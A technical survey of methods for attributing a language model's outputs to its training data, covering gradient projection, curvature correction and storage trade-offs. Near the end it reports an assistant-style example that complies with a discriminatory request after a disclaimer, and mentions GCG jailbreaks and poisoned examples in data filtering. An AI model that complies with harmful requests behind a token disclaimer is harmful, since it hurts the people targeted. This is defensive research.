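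This is because extra dimensions on one side can't make up for projection error on the other. If two single-token gradients have the same input and orthogonal output errors, their true inner product is zero, and they differ only in the part that S projects. With Gaussian matrices and 64 dimensions per side, the typical error in the estimated inner product is about 13% of the product of the gradients' lengths, compared with 1.6% for a dense projection to 4,096 dimensions. To match that, S would need about 4,096 rows, which is no compression for a layer with 4,096 outputs.

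The penalty is smaller for many other pairs. If the inputs are also at right angles, the typical error is 1.6% for both kinds of projection. The gradient of a long text sums contributions from many different tokens, so some of the errors cancel. Two texts with the same wording are closer to the bad case, because they give the layer similar inputs.

The theorem doesn't describe LoGra exactly, because LoGra computes the projected curvature matrix directly instead of assuming K-FAC's form. Hu and colleagues tested only one-sided projections, so they did not measure the penalty. The reduced computation is often worth the extra storage, and in *GRASS*, Hu and colleagues use LoGra as the baseline to improve on.

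### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues used two-sided projection to search their model's entire training corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a web corpus with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. At LoGra's 3.5 KB per token, sketches of this corpus would fill about 560 TB.

Their method, TrackStar, saves space by pooling layers. It joins the gradient matrices of every four consecutive layers, keeps attention and feed-forward weights separate, and leaves out the token embeddings. For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives 16 blocks. Projecting each block to 64 by 64 yields 65,536 numbers per passage and an index of 87 TB. TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps:

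1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser already tracks during training. Doing this before projection keeps a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
2. Project each block from both sides.
3. Multiply by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the inner product of the two processed gradients, so it is a cosine similarity.

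The curvature matrix in step 3 is a weighted average of one matrix computed from training gradients and another from the gradients of all the queries. Many queries share a template such as "is located in the following country:", and without this mixture TrackStar tended to retrieve passages that resembled the template. Chang and colleagues set the weight so that the mixture suppresses roughly the 1,000 strongest directions shared by the queries, which gave the query matrix 90% of the weight in one experiment and 99% in the other. Unlike an ordinary influence score, a passage's score for one fact therefore depends on which other facts the analyst asks about.

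The corrections were tested by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for statements of 5,415 facts. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high a method ranks a sentence that states the fact. It is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one always comes second.

| Method | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |
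| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Projected gradients, no corrections | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| With unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With unit length and ordinary curvature, as in LoGra | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| With unit length, ordinary curvature and optimiser correction | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar, with mixed curvature | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling to unit length made the largest difference to the MRR. In the search of C4, unscaled scores were often highest for long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Projection may contribute, because its error is proportional to the lengths of the gradients. Among millions of unrelated passages, those with the largest gradients will have the largest accidental scores.

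TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per fact, as earlier studies had done. It did much worse on the full set, so results from a small candidate pool are a poor guide to performance in a search of millions. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the missing length correction and to TRAK's use of one average prediction error per text instead of a separate one for each token.

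TrackStar could probably have done better with more storage. Results for the two smaller models had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions, but results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving when Chang and colleagues reached their memory limit.

### Stating a fact and influencing the model

In the search of all 365 million passages, BM25 had an MRR of 0.687 and TrackStar had 0.338. TrackStar did better on the tail-patch test, scoring +2.11% to BM25's +0.83%. The passages TrackStar retrieved raised a fact's probability more than even the Wikipedia sentences known to state that fact.

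The retrieved passages suggest several reasons. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name in it. When the query was about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. When it was about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu with ties to Ethiopia. Such passages could make the right answer more likely without stating it, by strengthening associations between names and places.

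Other results were noise. TrackStar's top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a podcast description that had nothing to do with cars. TrackStar also did worse on the most common facts. The model may have learned these early in training, which would leave their gradients at the final checkpoint too small to identify the passages it learned them from.

The tail-patch test gives TrackStar an advantage over keyword search because both the test and TrackStar use gradients from the final model. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training could score low on both.

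The gap narrowed as the models improved. TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher for larger models and later checkpoints. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact.

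## Sparse projections and coordinate sampling with GraSS

LoGra and TrackStar multiply every token's input and output error by dense random matrices. Hu and colleagues' method, GraSS (gradient sparsification and sparse projection), avoids most of this arithmetic by discarding most of the gradient and projecting the rest with a matrix that consists almost entirely of zeros. GraSS works on any gradient, and a variant called FactGraSS handles linear layers.

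### Zeros in the gradient of a single example

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's value is negative before ReLU for some example, small changes to the weights feeding that unit do not alter the network's output, so the derivatives for those weights are zero. If half the units in a layer are negative for an example, at least half the entries in that layer's gradient are zero.

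Averaging gradients over a batch removes most of the zeros, because different examples switch off different units. If each of ten examples independently switches off half the units, a given unit is off for all ten about once in a thousand times. Attribution can use the zeros because it needs a separate gradient for each example.

Language models benefit less from skipping zeros. The gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens, and this sum has fewer zeros, as with a batch. GPT-2 and Llama also use activation functions smoother than ReLU. These functions produce many values near zero but few exact zeros, and a program can skip only exact zeros without changing the result. On these models, GraSS has to save time by ignoring some coordinates.

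### One addition per coordinate

The sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform uses a matrix P with only s non-zero entries in each column. These entries are in randomly chosen rows, and each is +1/√s or −1/√s with equal probability. Multiplying a gradient by P adds each gradient entry, after scaling, to s of the k outputs, whereas a dense projection adds it to all k.

Hu and colleagues usually set s to 1. Each column then has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1, which makes the transform a count sketch with one row of buckets. Count sketches for data streams often keep several independent rows and take the median of their estimates. The transform takes one addition per non-zero gradient entry, and k sets only the number of buckets. A gradient with 8 billion entries therefore takes at most 8 billion additions at any k, about a thirty-fifth of the operations in a Hadamard transform.

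Making the projection sparse weakens its guarantee. *FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) cites theory in which s must grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated distortion. With s = 1, the transform has the same weakness as the count sketch on gradients dominated by a few entries.

### Why random additions are slow on a GPU

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. In a simple implementation, each thread reads some gradient entries and adds them to random buckets in the GPU's main memory. The GPU moves data fastest in contiguous blocks, so accessing scattered addresses wastes much of its memory bandwidth. Two threads that add to the same bucket must also take turns, or one addition would overwrite the other. Threads wait more when there are fewer buckets, so the transform can be slowest when k is small.

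Hu and colleagues wrote GPU code that divides the input among threads so that fewer of them collide. For vectors of 131,072 entries, it ran faster than dense multiplication at k = 256 and above.

Dwaraknath and colleagues changed the sketch to suit the hardware. They divide the coordinates and the buckets into the same number of blocks, and each block of buckets receives entries from only a few blocks of coordinates. A group of threads can then total one block of buckets in its own fast memory and write the result to main memory once. On a small MNIST network, this was up to 3.2 times as fast as the GraSS code at about the same LDS. If each of 16 coordinate blocks feeds only one block of buckets, a gradient with all its weight in one block uses only a sixteenth of the sketch. Connecting each coordinate block to more blocks of buckets spreads the weight better, but the program has to read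 the input more often.

### Sampling before sketching

The sparse projection has to read the whole gradient, even with one addition per entry. GraSS first applies a mask that keeps m of the p coordinates, with m between k and p, and then sketches those m numbers down to k. Both steps take time proportional to m.

A random mask keeps the same randomly chosen coordinates of every gradient. Hu and colleagues call a learned mask a selective mask. They give each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, then optimise the weights so that inner products between weighted gradients correlate closely with those between full gradients, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The coordinates with the largest weights form the mask. The objective contains no inverse curvature matrix, so it favours coordinates that reproduce plain inner products, which may not be the best ones for influence scores.

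Hu and colleagues tested these options inside TRAK with ten model checkpoints, on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2 and a Music Transformer trained on piano performances, each with 5,000 training examples. They computed each LDS from 50 random halves of the training data. They tuned the damping separately for every method and value of k on a tenth of the test examples, then measured the LDS on the rest. The table shows results at k = 8,192, and its times cover only compression. The last row is the projector in TRAK's software, which they describe as a fast transform.

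| | ResNet-9, LDS | ResNet-9, time | Music Transformer, LDS | Music Transformer, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.13 s | 0.147 | 0.52 s |
| Learned mask alone | 0.429 | 0.11 s | 0.159 | 0.43 s |
| Sparse projection alone | 0.475 | 17.5 s | 0.386 | 21.3 s |
| GraSS, random mask | 0.455 | 0.40 s | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| GraSS, learned mask | 0.458 | 0.29 s | 0.339 | 2.7 s |
| Fast transform | 0.475 | 81.9 s | 0.401 | 269.9 s |

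The sparse projection alone matches the fast transform on ResNet-9 and comes close on Music Transformer, so using one non-zero entry per column does little harm here. The speed comparison is less certain, because TRAK's projector may actually be dense.

GraSS with a random mask is over 40 times as fast as the sparse projection on ResNet-9 and about 8 times as fast on Music Transformer. It loses 4% of the LDS on ResNet-9 and 12% on Music Transformer, even though Hu and colleagues kept 524,288 of 13.3 million coordinates for Music Transformer and only 32,768 of 4.8 million for ResNet-9.

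With only 4,096 dimensions, the fast transform reached 0.450 on ResNet-9 and 0.359 on Music Transformer, so GraSS must store roughly twice as many numbers per example, or more, for similar accuracy. For a large index that serves many queries, reading the extra numbers could take more time than the faster compression saved.

### FactGraSS for linear layers

GraSS starts from a full gradient. In slides from September 2025, Hu and colleagues note that building this gradient for a linear layer can take longer than compressing it, and that LoGra is faster for such layers because it never builds the full gradient.

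Replacing LoGra's two dense matrices with sparse ones is impractical because each matrix shortens a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers to 64, and the sparse transform is slow at that output size. It would be fast with 256 outputs per matrix, but the sketch would then have 65,536 numbers per layer, and its curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries.

FactGraSS avoids both problems in three steps:

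1. Keep √m coordinates of each token's input and √m of its output error, using the same positions for every token and example.
2. Multiply the shortened vectors and add up the products over all tokens. The result is a small matrix containing m exact entries of the full gradient, those where the chosen rows and columns cross.
3. Sketch these m entries down to k with the sparse projection.

For a square layer with p weights, LoGra needs about √(kp) multiplications per token on each side. FactGraSS needs m multiplications per token for the small gradient, plus m additions for the sketch, so it does less arithmetic when m is below √(kp), ignoring constant factors. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer with k = 4,096, √(kp) is 262,144. Hu and colleagues kept 128 coordinates per side, so m was 16,384. For a 1,000-token text, FactGraSS then needs about 16 million multiplications and LoGra about 0.5 billion.

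The GraSS paper compares the methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from WikiText. Here k is the number of values stored per layer, and the times are for k = 4,096.

| | LDS, k = 256 | LDS, k = 1,024 | LDS, k = 4,096 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask on both sides | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |
| Sparse projection on both sides | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 136.5 s |
| FactGraSS, random mask | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
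| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |

At k = 4,096, all four perform about equally well, and FactGraSS is 3.5 times as fast as LoGra. At smaller k, the mask alone is clearly worse than the others.

FactGraSS stores as many numbers per example as LoGra, so its index is no smaller. Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with a much larger set of 232,585 passages and a total budget of 16.6 GiB. FactGraSS reached an LDS of 0.097, compared with 0.207 for their own method, LoRIF, which stores each sketch more compactly.

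### A faster step in a slow pipeline

Hu and colleagues also ran FactGraSS on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. At k = 4,096 per layer, it compressed 73,811 tokens per second on one GPU, 2.7 times LoGra's 26,863. The speedup is far smaller than the saving in arithmetic, probably because GPUs are efficient at dense multiplication.

The whole caching stage, which computes and saves the sketches, gained much less. Throughput rose about 18%, from 7,367 to 8,681 tokens per second, and 15–17% at smaller k. At these speeds, LoGra takes 136 seconds per million tokens, including 37 for compression. FactGraSS cuts compression to 14 seconds, but the other 100 or so remain because both methods must run the model forwards and backwards on every text and save the results. Even instantaneous compression would make the stage only about 38% faster. The "up to 165% faster throughput"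 in Hu and colleagues' abstract refers to the compression step. For the full billion tokens, FactGraSS would shorten the caching stage from about 38 hours to 32.

Hu and colleagues give only one example as evidence of accuracy at this scale. They gave Llama the prompt "To improve data privacy", took the ten highest-ranked passages, removed outliers such as error messages and repeated words, and chose the most relevant of the rest. The chosen passage was about the jailing of journalists and mentioned the privacy policies of news websites. Because they picked it for its relevance, it can't show that the ranking was accurate. They also had to assume that Llama had trained on this text.

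Heo and colleagues later compared GraSS rankings with full-gradient EK-FAC rankings on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their version of GraSS combined masks on both sides with a count sketch. At the same storage, it agreed with EK-FAC less closely than their own method, which learns its directions from the data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they also tried applying EK-FAC's curvature correction to the gradients before masking, which generally worked worse than estimating the curvature from the finished sketches.

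### When it is safe to discard coordinates

A random mask alone reached an LDS of 0.424 on ResNet-9 while keeping 0.17% of the gradient. Sampling estimates plain inner products well when the weight is spread evenly across entries, but badly when a few entries hold most of it. If two unrelated gradients of length 1 each have a million entries of equal size, estimating their inner product from a scaled-up sample of 10,000 entries gives a typical error of 0.01, about the same as a dense projection to 10,000 dimensions. Zeros reduce the compute needed for a sparse projection, but they make sampling riskier because a random mask on a mostly zero gradient keeps mostly zeros.

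Influence scores also involve the curvature matrix, which a program using a mask builds from only the retained coordinates. The resulting score is exactly the influence score for a model in which only those parameters can change. A mask is therefore safe if retraining a small subset of the parameters would change the outputs in much the same way as retraining all of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy is common in large networks, but they did not test the idea, and they leave open the theoretical question of why the mask works so well.

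Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, study the same random mask, which they call "dropout". They prove a smaller upper bound on its error than on a Gaussian projection's. This does not show that the mask is more accurate, since either bound may be far above the actual error, and they acknowledge that theirs may be loose. They also flipped 20% of the labels in several language datasets and used influence scores to find the errors. With a compressed size of 16, the mask separated wrong labels from correct ones about as well as the Gaussian projection, but its results varied more between runs with a size of 2.

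Zhang and Amiri also fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on 2,000 texts, removed the 40% with the highest scores, and trained it again on the rest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25.23 to 26.80 with the mask's scores and 26.79 with LoGra's. Removing random texts raised it to 26.49, so most of the increase came from having less data. Both tests measure whether a method can separate large groups of examples, which is easier than ranking individual ones.

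In two sets of GPT-2 experiments, masks hurt the LDS more when the sketch was smaller. Li and colleagues added masks to LoRIF. When its projection kept a quarter of each layer's width on both sides, a learned mask left the LDS unchanged at 0.207 and a random one lowered it to 0.199. When the projection kept only a sixteenth, the LDS fell from 0.139 to 0.114 with the learned mask and to 0.126 with the random one. In Hu and colleagues' results, the mask caught up only at the largest k.

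Learning the mask did not reliably help in either team's experiments, so choosing better coordinates may matter less than keeping enough of them. The larger losses on Music Transformer suggest that the number needed depends on the model. An analyst can check whether a mask is large enough without retraining by applying several random masks during the same pass over the data and comparing the rankings. If the rankings disagree, the mask is too small. Agreement is weaker evidence that the mask is large enough, because every mask could share the same error.

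## Storing gradients as low-rank factors with LoRIF

Reading the stored gradients takes up most of the query time, and faster compression doesn't make them smaller. When Li and colleagues used LoGra to index 232,585 passages for GPT-2, one batch of queries took 211 seconds, about 96% of it spent loading the stored gradients. A larger projection gives better attributions but takes longer to load. It also enlarges the projected curvature matrix, which has k² entries for a layer with k stored numbers. If LoGra kept a quarter of the width on each side of a GPT-2 feed-forward layer, which has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, k would be 147,456. The curvature matrix for that one layer would take 87 GB at four bytes per number.

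LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) reduces both requirements. It starts with LoGra's two-sided projection, stores each projected gradient as a product of thin matrices, and keeps only the directions of highest curvature.

### One layer at rank one

One of GPT-2's attention layers has 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Projecting each side of its gradient to an eighth of its width gives a 96-by-96 matrix M, or 9,216 numbers per example. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes M as a sum of outer products, ordered from largest to smallest. At rank one, LoRIF keeps only the largest, uvᵀ, and stores it as two vectors of 96 entries each. These 192 numbers are 48 times fewer than M has. At rank c, LoRIF keeps the c largest outer products and stores 192c numbers.

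LoRIF finds u and v by power iteration. It multiplies a starting vector v by M to get u, multiplies u by Mᵀ to get a new v, and repeats. Each round strengthens the largest component relative to the others. If M is diag(5, 1) and v starts at (1, 1), v points along (25, 1) after one round and (625, 1) after two, so a few rounds are enough.

The inner product of two gradients stored this way is (u·u′)(v·v′), which a program can compute without rebuilding either matrix. The same formula applies to the gradients of two single tokens, so rank-one storage represents a whole text by one input vector and one output error. A text's gradient is a sum over all its tokens and could have a much higher rank, but Li and colleagues explain that the tokens' contributions are highly correlated, so a few directions hold most of the gradient's squared length.

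The factorisation can discard parts of a gradient that matter to some queries. For example, the rank-one version of diag(5, 1) is diag(5, 0), which keeps 96% of the squared length. But a query with the projected gradient diag(0, 3) has an inner product of 3 with the original and 0 with the stored version. Errors from random projection average out over many draws of P, whereas the factorisation always removes the weaker parts of a text's gradient. A long document with one relevant sentence could therefore lose most of that sentence's contribution.

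Grosse and colleagues had already used low-rank storage for queries. On a model with 52 billion parameters, they multiplied each query gradient by the inverse curvature and stored the result at rank 32, which barely changed the influence scores. They could then hold hundreds of queries in memory and score them all each time they recomputed a training gradient. LoRIF instead compresses and stores the training gradients, usually at rank one, to avoid recomputing them.

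### Why a wider projection beats a higher rank

Storing a projected d-by-d gradient as rank-c factors takes 2cd numbers. With 768 numbers, we can store a 96-by-96 gradient at rank four or a 384-by-384 gradient, which has 16 times as many entries, at rank one. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, doubling d improved the linear datamodeling score (LDS) more than quadrupling c did, even though it added less storage.

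Increasing the rank brings diminishing returns because the largest components come first. It also only brings the stored copy closer to the projected gradient, which the projection has already distorted. A wider projection reduces that distortion. Two-sided projection is least accurate for pairs of gradients that have the same input but orthogonal output errors. For these pairs, the typical error in the inner product falls from about 10% of the product of the gradients' lengths at 96 dimensions per side to about 5% at 384.

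Li and colleagues recommend making the projection as wide as resources allow before raising the rank. At their widest projection, going from rank 1 to rank 32 raised the LDS from 0.207 to 0.343, though they also kept four times as many curvature directions. Storage grew from 17 to 511 GiB.

### Inverting the curvature without building it

Let Φ be the matrix that has one layer's n training sketches as its rows, so that the layer's damped curvature matrix is ΦᵀΦ + λI. LoRIF computes a truncated SVD of Φ, which keeps only the r largest singular values σⱼ and their directions wⱼ. The approximate curvature is then σⱼ² along each wⱼ and zero in every other direction. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, turns the influence score into

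score = (1/λ) [q·g − Σⱼ (σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ)) (wⱼ·q)(wⱼ·g)],

where q and g are now the projected query and training gradients.

The bracket is the plain inner product minus most of what the steep directions contributed. Suppose λ is 1 and the inner product is 10, of which 9 comes from a direction with σ² = 99 and 1 from a nearly flat direction. The correction removes 99% of the 9, which leaves 1.09, nearly all from the flat direction.

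LoRIF keeps directions beyond the first r in the plain inner product and treats them as having zero curvature. This does little harm if their actual curvature is well below λ. A direction with curvature λ/10 gets a weight 10% too large, while one with curvature λ gets twice the weight it should. So r has to cover the directions with curvature above about λ, which may be a small fraction of the k directions. On GPT-2, the LDS levelled off well before r reached k, even though the top tenth of the directions accounted for less than half of the sketches' total squared length.

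For the feed-forward layer with k = 147,456, storing 4,096 directions takes 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB. LoRIF computes these directions with a randomised algorithm that rebuilds the sketches from their factors one batch at a time, so Φ never has to fit in memory.

Li and colleagues found that, with the same projection, rank-one storage alone cut the query batch from 211 seconds to 11. Truncating the curvature as well cut it to 7 seconds.

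### Accuracy on GPT-2

To compute the LDS, Li and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the 232,585 WikiText-103 passages, and trained five models on each subset. They scored every method on 487 validation passages. In the table, "width kept" is the fraction of each layer's inputs and outputs that remains after projection, and query time is the total for all 487 queries.

| Method | Width kept | Rank | LDS | Storage | Query time |
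|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | all | full | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 1/4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 1/8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 1/8 | full | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| Gradient similarity, no curvature | 1/8 | full | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGra | 1/16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 1/4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
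| LoGra | 1/32 | full | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |
| Final-layer representation similarity | – | – | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.2 s |

LoRIF's best accuracy and its largest storage savings come from different settings. At rank 32, it has a higher LDS than LoGra with 11% less storage, but it answers queries more slowly, and building its index took 6 hours, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra. At rank 1, it roughly matches LoGra's lower scores with about a ninth of the storage.

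Gradient similarity used the same projection and storage as LoGra at 1/8 width but left out the inverse curvature matrix. That lowered the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058, so on this test the curvature contributes far more than the raw similarity of the gradients. Park and colleagues saw a similar drop when they removed the inverse from TRAK. A better sketch can't make up for the missing inverse, because it would only approximate the plain inner product more accurately. Comparing final-layer activations did even worse, with an LDS barely above zero.

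EK-FAC's lead over LoRIF (an LDS of 0.394 against 0.343) is harder to interpret because it combines losses from projection and low-rank storage with the effect of a different curvature approximation. An ablation without the rank factorisation had an LDS of 0.388, which suggests that low-rank storage causes most of the gap. However, LoRIF's curvature estimate could also be better than EK-FAC's and offset some of the projection loss.

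Li and colleagues also tested removing single examples. They chose 50 of 1,024 passages at random and retrained GPT-2 without each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs, to separate the small effect of one passage from training noise. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF at rank 32 and 0.365 for LoGra. Both scores were averages over 50 trained models, so an analyst with a single model should expect less accuracy.

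Deleting each query's top-ranked passages from the full dataset showed little difference between LoRIF and LoGra. Over ten queries, deleting the top 128 raised perplexity by 0.87 for LoRIF and 0.90 for LoGra. Deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGra.

Heo and colleagues compared LoRIF on GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with their own method, which learns its compression directions from the training gradients, and found LoRIF less accurate at equal storage. Their version of LoRIF kept only 256 curvature directions per layer. Li and colleagues used the same number on Olmo 3 but up to 16,384 on GPT-2, so the GPT-2 comparison may understate how accurate LoRIF can be.

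### Olmo 3 and Apertus

The largest tests used LoRIF at rank one on two open models, Olmo 3 7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and Apertus 70B with 3.8 million. For each model, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from another fine-tuning dataset and used the model's own answers as queries. They could not retrain models of this size, so they measured tail-patch scores. Each score came from one training step on all the top-ranked examples together, 8 for Olmo and 48 for Apertus, so the results aren't comparable with Chang and colleagues' scores for TrackStar.

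| Model and method | Width kept | Tail-patch score | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, LoGra | 1/128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF | 1/128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF | 1/16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Olmo 3 7B, gradient similarity | 1/128 | 0.411% | 1,639 GiB | 781 s |
| Olmo 3 7B, representation similarity | – | 0.144% | 17 GiB | 7 s |
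| Apertus 70B, LoGra | 1/512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF | 1/256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF | 1/64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

At the same width on Olmo, LoRIF uses a twentieth of LoGra's storage. Its score is about 9% lower, which is within the margin of error. Using some of the saved storage for a wider projection raises the score substantially. In an Olmo attention layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, LoGra stores a 32-by-32 gradient, or 1,024 numbers. LoRIF at 1/16 width represents a 256-by-256 gradient with 512 numbers, and its tail-patch score is 1.8 times LoGra's.

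Gradient similarity reaches three quarters of LoGra's score here, so curvature matters much less than on GPT-2. The tail-patch metric may be part of the reason, because a small step of plain gradient descent on a training example changes the query's loss roughly in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, without any inverse curvature. On GPT-2, however, tail-patch scores and LDS agreed closely across the gradient-based methods, so the metric may not explain the whole difference.

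Li and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how relevant each method's top-ranked example was to the query. On Olmo, it rated 18% of LoRIF's results completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGra's. Representation similarity had a higher average rating than LoGra (2.83 versus 2.49 out of 5) but only about a quarter of LoGra's tail-patch score.

One training example ranked first for many Olmo queries under both LoRIF and LoGra, although representation similarity did not retrieve it. In the example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, using fiction as a pretext, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries were about other sensitive subjects, such as verbal abuse and legal negligence. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and complying, which a developer could correct by rewriting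 such examples. They did not test this explanation by retraining Olmo without the example.

These experiments covered only fine-tuning data, and a pretraining corpus is far larger. LoRIF still has to compute a gradient for every training example, which took about 68 hours for Olmo and at least 180 for Apertus, even with long texts truncated. At 1/16 width, LoRIF took about 4 hours longer than LoGra to build the Olmo index and saved 5 minutes per batch of 1,000 queries. An analyst would have to run nearly 50 batches to make up the extra time, so for most projects the smaller index and better scores matter more than the faster queries.

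### Rank-one storage as a data filter

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran backpropagation through only the last four transformer blocks to shorten the gradient computation. They stored each layer's 32-by-32 projected gradient at rank one, as 64 numbers instead of 1,024, and dropped the curvature correction. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

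They wanted to find ordinary-looking examples that make a model less safe. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with those of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of GCG by up to 22%. GCG is an automated attack that adds text to harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. Their method worked better than filtering with a language model as judge or with an earlier gradient-based method.

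The inverse of the curvature matrix changes the order of the examples as well as the size of their scores, and LoGra lost most of its LDS on GPT-2 without it. This weakens Reddy and colleagues' argument that they could leave out the curvature because they needed only a ranking. The filtering results support their choice better, because removing a fifth of a dataset doesn't require an exact ranking.

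## Learned directions and one-bit storage with EOGP

A random projection gives every direction an equal share of the stored numbers, including directions in which the training gradients hardly differ. Learning the directions from the model or its data could make better use of the same storage. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) kept the directions in which the loss curves most. They found these with Arnoldi iteration, which starts from a random vector and, in their case, multiplies it by the Hessian 200 times. Each multiplication amplifies the directions of high curvature. They then projected every gradient onto the few directions with the highest curvature and divided each coordinate by its curvature, which avoids inverting a large matrix.

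Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence to look for 256 shuffled sentence pairs among 4,096 on a translation model. With ten directions, Arnoldi had an average precision of 48% (100% would mean that all the shuffled pairs ranked first), against 31% for a random projection of the same size. On an MNIST network with wrong labels, the random projection did slightly better, at 88% against 84%. Schioppa and colleagues defend dropping flat directions on the grounds that inverting a curvature near zero turns a small estimation error into a large one. But in Wang and colleagues' tests of ASTRA, including flat directions improved predictions of retraining, and they cite Arnoldi as a method that may discard them.

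### Which directions preserve influence

Heo and colleagues asked which k numbers per training example best preserve influence scores when nobody yet knows the queries. They begin by splitting the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients:

g̃ = (F + λI)^(−½)g and q̃ = (F + λI)^(−½)q.

The influence score is then the plain inner product q̃ᵀg̃. They call this step half-whitening, and TrackStar uses a similar one.

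The analysis covers every linear compression. A program stores the k numbers Pg and later estimates the score as qᵀMPg, where M is any p-by-k matrix. The aim is to choose P and M so as to minimise

average over g of the maximum over q of [qᵀ((F + λI)⁻¹ − MP)g]², subject to qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹q ≤ 1.

Without the limit on q, scaling up q would always increase the error, so there would be no maximum. The limit applies to the query's damped self-influence. After half-whitening, it requires only that q̃ have length at most 1, so queries may point in any direction and all directions count equally.

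In the new coordinates the error is q̃ᵀ(I − R)g̃, where R = (F + λI)^½MP(F + λI)^½ has rank at most k. The vector (I − R)g̃ is the difference between the half-whitened gradient g̃ and its reconstruction Rg̃. The error is largest when the query is parallel to this vector, and the squared error is then the vector's squared length. This worst-case error doesn't depend on the query, so the problem is to reconstruct the half-whitened gradients from k numbers with the smallest average squared error.

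The best reconstruction within a given k-dimensional subspace is the perpendicular projection onto it. The best subspace is spanned by the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the average outer product g̃g̃ᵀ. These are the top k principal components, computed without subtracting the mean. The remaining error is the sum of the other eigenvalues.

If the average outer product of the original training gradients were F, these eigenvalues would be μ/(μ + λ), and their sum would be the effective dimension. With curvatures of 1/j² for j up to 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the sum is about 15.1, and keeping 50 components leaves an error of 1.9, or 12% of the total. The largest components would also be the directions of highest curvature, which Arnoldi is used to find. In practice, the two methods can select different directions, because F averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions,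 while the training gradients use the real labels.

The guarantee depends on treating all query directions alike. Suppose the half-whitened training gradients have a typical size of 3 along one direction and 1 along another, and only one number can be stored per example. PCA keeps the first direction, so every example gets a score of zero for a query along the second. No other choice has a smaller worst-case error, but keeping the second direction would work better for an analyst whose queries all lie along it. If queries resemble the training examples on average, the PCA components also minimise the average squared error. They are a poor choice when the queries concern behaviour that is rare in the training data.

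A similar problem affects rare training examples, because the objective averages over examples. A direction that appears in only one poisoned example in 10,000 adds very little to the average, so PCA will probably drop it, while a random projection would keep some of it. Heo and colleagues did not test this case.

### Choosing the directions in two stages

The average weight matrix in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has about 70 million entries, far too many for PCA on its full gradients. Eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP) therefore approximates the best directions for each weight matrix in two stages.

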